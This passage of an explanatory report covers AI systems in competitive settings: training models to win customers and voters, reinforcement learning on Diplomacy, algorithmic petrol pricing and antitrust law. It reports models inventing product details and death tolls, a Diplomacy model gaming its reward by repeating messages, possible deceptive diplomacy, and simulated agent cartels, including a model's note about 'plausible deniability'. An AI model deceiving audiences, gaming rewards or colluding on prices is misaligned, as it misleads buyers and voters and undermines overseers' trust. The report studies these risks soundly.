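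Models also fail to reproduce some human behaviour. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing, since a stranger has less chance to return a favour. One Qwen model cooperated every time in both conditions, and Microsoft's Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one.

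### Training models to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to succeed against competitors, which none of the models above had been trained to do. The two models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates or social media posts about real news stories.

For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers, voters or readers, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority chose and discarded the other. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the results of the second method. A gain of 5.9 points means that the trained model's text beat the untrained model's text in 55.9 per cent of comparisons.

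| Task and model | Gain in success | Flagged texts before training | Flagged texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

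GPT-4o flagged sales pitches that misrepresented the product, as well as speeches and posts with numbers that did not come from the source. In one pitch, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from 78 to 80.

Flagged content increased in five of the six rows, but the paper's summary makes this sound more dramatic than it is. It reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14 per cent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The increase in flagged content in Qwen's social media posts is much larger and harder to dismiss.

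El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of short biographies. Training still increased success and, on average, made misleading sales pitches more common. But it did not make invented numbers in campaign speeches more common, so how much deception this training produces depends on the audience. People also favoured the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices.

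#### Why telling the models to be truthful wasn't enough

The models were prompted to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the story, but also to write pitches that sell, speeches that are "as compelling as possible" and posts that get the most likes. The training rewarded only the text's appeal, because the audience chose the text it liked and nobody checked whether it was true.

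Suppose that a model told to be truthful still exaggerates in 1 per cent of its pitches, and that customers prefer an exaggerated pitch to an honest one 60 per cent of the time. The model writes two pitches for each product and El and Zou's method keeps the winner. The share of exaggerated pitches among the winners is

0.01² + 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.6 ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 per cent. A model trained on the winners would exaggerate slightly more often, and another round of the same selection would raise the share again. Both pitches were written under the same instruction to be truthful, so the instruction can't affect which one wins. The training may even weaken it, because the model learns from examples in which that instruction is followed by an exaggeration.

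Checking each pitch against the product description before training would remove the advantage of lying. Real customers might also punish a lie, since they can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone.

### Reinforcement learning on full-press Diplomacy

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to play Diplomacy with messages. The reward came mainly from winning territory. The model gained 1 point for each supply centre it captured and lost 1 for each it gave up, with a bonus for holding more centres than it started with. It also earned 0.02 points for each message sent while players were planning their moves. The reward included nothing for keeping or breaking promises.

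The model played ten-phase games in groups of 16 that shared the same starting conditions. Training reinforced what the model did in games that scored above their group's average. Yan and colleagues analysed two runs of 3,200 games each, one in which the model improved and one in which it did not.

To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the transcripts through a separate model, Google's Gemma 3, and recorded which of its features became more active on text from later in the training. A feature is an internal pattern that tends to respond to one kind of content, such as royal titles. The researchers grouped similar features into proposed trends, and had other language models summarise whole games and suggest more trends.

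A proposed trend can sound convincing without being real, so Yan and colleagues tested whether it helped a reader tell early text from late text. They showed people two short excerpts, one from each end of the training, and asked which came later. Without a hint, people were right 48 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. With a proposed trend as a hint, the results varied:

| Trend proposed to increase with training | Correct answers with the hint | Change |
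|---|---|---|
| Dividing the map into "my" and "your" territory | 100% | +52 points |
| Speaking like an emperor | 83% | +35 points |
| Alliances against a shared enemy | 75% | +27 points |
| Reflecting on its own manipulation | 60% | +12 points |
| Offering one concession in exchange for another | 46% | −2 points |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | 33% | −15 points |
| Peace offers that hide a planned attack | 25% | −23 points |

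The evidence supported the hint about alliances against a shared enemy, although that hint helped readers less than the one about dividing the map into territories. The hint about exchanging concessions didn't help them at all. Calculated deception remains a hypothesis, because the hint about reflecting on manipulation helped readers only slightly and some of the published examples are ordinary notes about managing other powers. Language models used as judges also failed to confirm a similar trend, in which the trained model proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack.

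These results are all tentative. Yan and colleagues collected 277 answers for 18 hints, or about 15 per hint, so the result for alliances could be partly luck. The test was also poorly suited to detecting deception, because a 250-token excerpt is usually too short to include both a peace offer and the attack that follows it. The model might have become more deceptive without readers being able to see it. Counting broken promises at each stage of the training, as Duffy and colleagues did for untrained models, would be a better test.

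#### What the reward taught

The clearest effect of the reward was that the model began sending the same message repeatedly, which earned it 0.02 points each time. This behavior had little to do with politics, and it can be explained without any human example, so it is a good case of emergent conduct. The model also began to repeat its diary entries, which earned nothing, so the habit created by the reward spread to a similar activity.

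Its improvement may also come more from learning to operate the software than from better diplomacy. The failed run never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game, while the successful run began to learn it around the sixth of 25 training steps. The two runs' scores diverged three steps later.

In the later games, the model increasingly used royal titles and referred to Napoleon. This is harder to explain by the reward, because using a title doesn't capture supply centres and the other players didn't have to respect it. The grand tone might have intimidated some of them, or it might have appeared by chance in games that the model won for other reasons. In either case, the model must have learned about Napoleon from human text.

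Yan and colleagues then added ten of the trends, with examples, to the prompt of a Qwen3 model that hadn't trained on the game. Its average score as France rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They describe ten games with the new prompt and ten without, but the statistical test they report matches twenty of each. With ten, the gain would have borderline statistical significance. If the gain is real, a few pages of instructions gave the model some of the benefit of reinforcement learning, which would suggest that it could already form alliances, make threats and issue ultimatums, and only had to be prompted to do so more often.

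### The amplification problem

Training by reward can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally, as Tran and Yu found when their pricing models failed to learn price wars. In both El and Zou's experiment and the Diplomacy training, the model wrote the text, and training then made the successful versions more common. If a model never exaggerated, the calculation above would start from zero and stay there. A Diplomacy tactic that appears in one game in 10,000 has a 73 per cent chance of never appearing in a run of 3,200 games.

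So when betrayal or deception becomes more common during training, the increase is emergent in the sense that the reward caused it. But the reward may have amplified a habit that the model inherited from people.

Reward can still produce something new. Each round of training changes what the model does often, and therefore which variations it is likely to try next. Over a long enough run, these small changes could add up to a strategy that no person has used. DORA started with no human games and learned to play Diplomacy well, though it needed self-play designed for that purpose. The language models in these experiments had much less practice. El and Zou went through their training examples only once, and Yan and colleagues stopped after 25 steps.

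A better experiment would use the same reward to train several models that behave differently at the start. The model families that Liu and colleagues compared would suit this, because their versions already cooperate at very different rates in the same game. If the versions ended up cooperating and betraying at similar rates, the reward would be the better explanation for their final behaviour. If the rates still differed widely after long training, then the models' earlier training would still matter.

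## Pricing systems and agents in real use

In all of these experiments, researchers could read the prompt, work out the competitive price and rerun the game. Outside the laboratory, they often can't tell which firms use AI to set prices. The best field evidence comes from petrol stations and from software that went on sale years before language models could run a shop.

### Petrol stations in Germany

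Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins, the gap between a station's retail price and the wholesale price. The researchers had detailed price records because German stations must report every price change to a public authority as it happens, but they had to infer which stations had bought the software.

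Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article with the same title. Vendors promised software that would react quickly to the market, so the researchers tracked how many times a day each station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most clearly. If at least two of the four measures changed within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations met this criterion, and most of the changes came in summer 2017.

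Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a good manager might be more likely to buy the software and might earn higher margins even without it. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a head office may help all its stations buy software for reasons unrelated to any one of them. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent.

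Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, in which case they were almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none did. If the software had worked just by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations with no rivals.

An invented example shows why every station might have to adopt a pricing system. Two stations each sell 200 litres an hour at a margin of 11 cents, so each earns €22 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes 100 litres an hour from the other, it earns €30 an hour until the other matches the cut. Both then earn €20 an hour for the rest of a 17-hour day. Compared with keeping its original price, the first station ends the day €16 ahead if the other takes five hours to match the cut, but €31.50 behind if the other takes 15 minutes.

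A station therefore has no incentive to undercut a rival that has fast software. But if the rival relies on a manager who checks prices a few times a day, a station with the software can still gain by undercutting it. Based on their finding that mixing different kinds of seller weakens high prices, Keppo and colleagues suggest another explanation: the different kinds may fail to understand each other's signals.

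#### Whether the software had learned to collude

Where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This result partly reflects the method, which used changes in response speed to help identify adopters. But if the software had only made stations faster, they should also have followed price rises more quickly.

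In an earlier draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. They take the delay as a sign that the algorithms needed time to learn that undercutting was unprofitable. A fixed rule to match every price cut would probably have raised margins sooner. The draft used three signs of adoption and classed 30 per cent of stations as adopters, and its average increase in margins was only 9 per cent. In two-station markets where both stations adopted, the increase was 38 per cent, so the most important result barely depended on how adopters were identified.

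Using brands to predict adoption can still bias the results, because a head office that buys new software may change its pricing policy at the same time. The estimated effect of the software would then include the effect of the policy change.

The researchers also couldn't see which software each station used. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. Two rivals with the same software might share a pricing rule or even data, which would be quite different from two independent programs learning to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

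### Markups at firms that hire for AI pricing

Petrol is unusual in having public records of every price. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026) note in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* that firms in most industries don't usually disclose whether they use AI to set prices. For *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore searched American firms' online job adverts from 2010 to early 2024. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised a job that required AI skills and mentioned pricing. Such jobs grew from 0.12 per cent of all pricing jobs in 2010 to a peak of 1.61 per cent in 2021.

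Firms that moved further towards AI pricing also had larger increases in their markups (sales divided by the cost of the goods sold). A rise of one percentage point in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs was associated with an extra 0.26 per cent growth in its markup over 13 years. For a firm with sales of 1.50 dollars per dollar of costs, that is less than half a cent more in sales per dollar of costs. The link was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for firms' characteristics in 2010, and it was clear only among middle-sized firms.

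Job adverts are a rough measure of adoption because they miss firms that buy their software from a vendor, as a petrol station would, or give the work to engineers they already employ. They missed Uber's first automated surge pricing in 2012, for example, because engineers outside the pricing team had built it.

Adams and colleagues explain the higher markups without collusion. In their model, a firm with no competitors doesn't know how much different customers would pay, and AI helps it find out. A petrol station charges every driver the same posted price, so it has less use for detailed knowledge of each customer. This may explain why the German stations without competitors gained nothing.

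Neither study observes language models colluding. The German software was in use before language models became commercial pricing tools, and the list of AI skills in the job-advert study includes machine learning and chatbots but not large language models. But the German study shows that pricing software can soften competition in a real market, which the simulations could not establish.

### Known uses of generative AI in pricing

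Companies have begun to use generative AI, which includes language models, to set or suggest prices. Fish and colleagues list Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted such tools, and Keppo and colleagues report that Delta uses generative AI for some of its domestic fares. It is unclear from these accounts whether the software sets fares itself or recommends them to staff. This matters because a person who reviews each fare could break a collusive pattern between two programs, or knowingly keep it going.

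*LLP* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that suggests a price when someone lists an item on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. The software finds similar items from the past 90 days and gives the model their descriptions and prices. The model then writes out its reasoning and suggests a price, which the seller can accept with one click or change. If the model's confidence in the price seems too low, the software withholds the suggestion.

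By Wang and colleagues' measure, sellers' acceptance rate rose from 40 per cent with the previous system to 72 per cent with the language model when each covered 30 per cent of products. When suggestions covered 90 per cent of products, the rate was 47 per cent. Sellers make the final decision, but many evidently take the advice.

Unlike the sellers in the experiments, this model is trained to estimate prices accurately and isn't told to maximise profit. But it advises many people who compete with each other. If most of them accept its suggestions, its next suggestions will be based partly on those prices, and a price that was too high could persist without anyone intending it. Wang and colleagues' adoption figures can't show whether this happens.

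Another Xianyu feature gave sellers less control. China Daily reports that photos uploaded to a section called Xianyu Space were automatically turned into listings, and a user complained that there was no second confirmation. When journalists uploaded pictures of museum artefacts, the system recognised the artefacts, priced them and immediately put them up for sale. It is unclear whether this feature used the same pricing model.

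Anthropic's Project Vend let a Claude model set prices in a small shop with real customers. A single shop can show how a model sets prices when real money is involved, but testing for collusion would require at least one competitor.

Future systems may have aims closer to those in the experiments. *AIGP* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model pricing framework for large online marketplaces that pursues long-term goals, such as cumulative sales and return on investment. A threat of retaliation matters only when later results count, so competition between such systems would be more worrying than one-off advice about a used phone. However, according to Keppo and colleagues, real uses of language models in pricing are still too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

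### Why the law looks for an agreement

High prices are not illegal in themselves. Under the Sherman Act, the American law that Claude Opus 5 recognised in the vending simulation, a price-fixing case requires an agreement between competitors. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own doesn't break competition law in most jurisdictions. Authorities have concentrated on communication because they can rarely be certain that collusion caused a high price.

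If two shops use separate models that collude tacitly, buyers may pay as much as they would to a cartel, but a prosecutor would have little basis for a case because nobody has agreed to anything. If the models instead settle on a price by email, as the agents in the simulated cartels did, there is a written agreement, but the prosecutor would still have to connect it to the shops' owners.

#### Competitors that share software

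Most existing cases concern competitors that use the same software. Lawyers call this a hub and spokes, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. The best-known hub is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In November 2025, the US Justice Department settled its civil case against the company. Under the settlement, RealPage may use only rental data that is at least 12 months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor.

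The settlement restricts the flow of confidential data between competitors but doesn't ban pricing algorithms. This restriction resembles Bichler and colleagues' proposal to give pricing software delayed or summarised data. But the sellers in most of the experiments needed only each other's current public prices to keep their own prices high, so a similar settlement would not have stopped them.

A price-fixing case requires an agreement among the competitors themselves, which lawyers call the rim of the wheel, as well as a shared hub. In December 2024, a court in Seattle allowed a case involving the software company Yardi to go ahead on the theory that its customers had fixed prices. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotel software, involving Cendyn and Caesars Entertainment, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. None of these rulings decided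 whether the software had raised prices.

#### "The model did it"

The Justice Department has begun to apply this reasoning to language models. Daniel Glad, who leads its criminal antitrust enforcement, discussed them in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. In his main example, two competitors give the same model confidential data about their prices or capacity and follow its recommendations. Glad thinks this could amount to an agreement if each competitor understands that its data will shape the advice the other receives.

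He also suggested that a general-purpose model could become a hub because most AI providers train on users' inputs by default. That seems a less likely route to a cartel, because the model would have to absorb one firm's figures well enough to change its advice to another, and the firms would have to know this was happening.

Glad said that "The model did it" is no substitute for compliance with the law. In his view, intent lies in a person's decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, regardless of who or what wrote the pricing rule. An owner who read her model's emails about a cartel and left it running would therefore be in a much worse position than one who asked it for profit and never checked what it did. This could give owners a reason not to check. Glad answers that a company can't claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology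 works. However, a poor compliance programme is not a crime unless there is also an agreement.

The law firm DLA Piper called the speech the clearest preview yet of how the department will prosecute such conduct. Glad himself said he was not previewing a theory for charging anyone or making new law. He warned firms that a model won't shield them if they agree to fix prices, but his remarks don't extend the law to separate models that set parallel prices.

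Software may make an agreement easier to prove when there is one. Each query to a pricing assistant leaves a log, and the engineers, data scientists and sales staff behind a product may know what it does. In January 2026, the department paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, to someone who exposed bid-rigging in online auctions of used cars. Claude Fable 5's private note about "plausible deniability" would be damaging evidence in a real case. Notes about price wars would be much weaker evidence, since some models in the experiments wrote about retaliation but never retaliated.

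#### Judging the pricing rule itself

Clark and Ershov discuss having authorities examine pricing rules instead of looking for communication. A regulator could test an algorithm in simulated markets before a firm used it, and flag it if it kept prices high by punishing price cuts. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if stronger evidence of algorithmic collusion appeared, the law could make firms prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement. It also raised the possibility of making outside software suppliers liable.

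Such tests suit a program with a fixed rule better than a language model. A small change to the prompt or a change of currency can raise or lower a model's prices. A model could therefore pass a regulator's test and then charge much more with the firm's own prompt. The regulator would have to test the whole system as the firm uses it, and retest it after each important change.

### What field data would have to record

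To show that language models were colluding in a real market, researchers would first need to know which model set each price, what instructions and information it had, what messages it exchanged with competitors, if any, and whether a person could overrule it. Without these details, they couldn't tell whether the models had formed a cartel on their own, their owners had asked for one, or two firms were following the same supplier's advice.

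Prices alone wouldn't be enough either. Researchers would need costs and sales to estimate the competitive price, and would need to see how a model reacts when a rival cuts its price for an unrelated reason, such as clearing old stock before a move. It would be good evidence of punishment if the model reacted more strongly than it would under ordinary competition, and strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable for the rival. Comparing markets where all, some or none of the sellers used language models, as the petrol study did for older software, would help show whether the models had caused the high prices.

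An investigator could rerun a language model's past decisions under changed conditions, as Tran and Yu did with GPT-5.2, which wasn't possible with the petrol stations. The firm would need to have kept complete logs and the exact version of its model. The investigator would also need the developer's help, because a later version might choose a different price.
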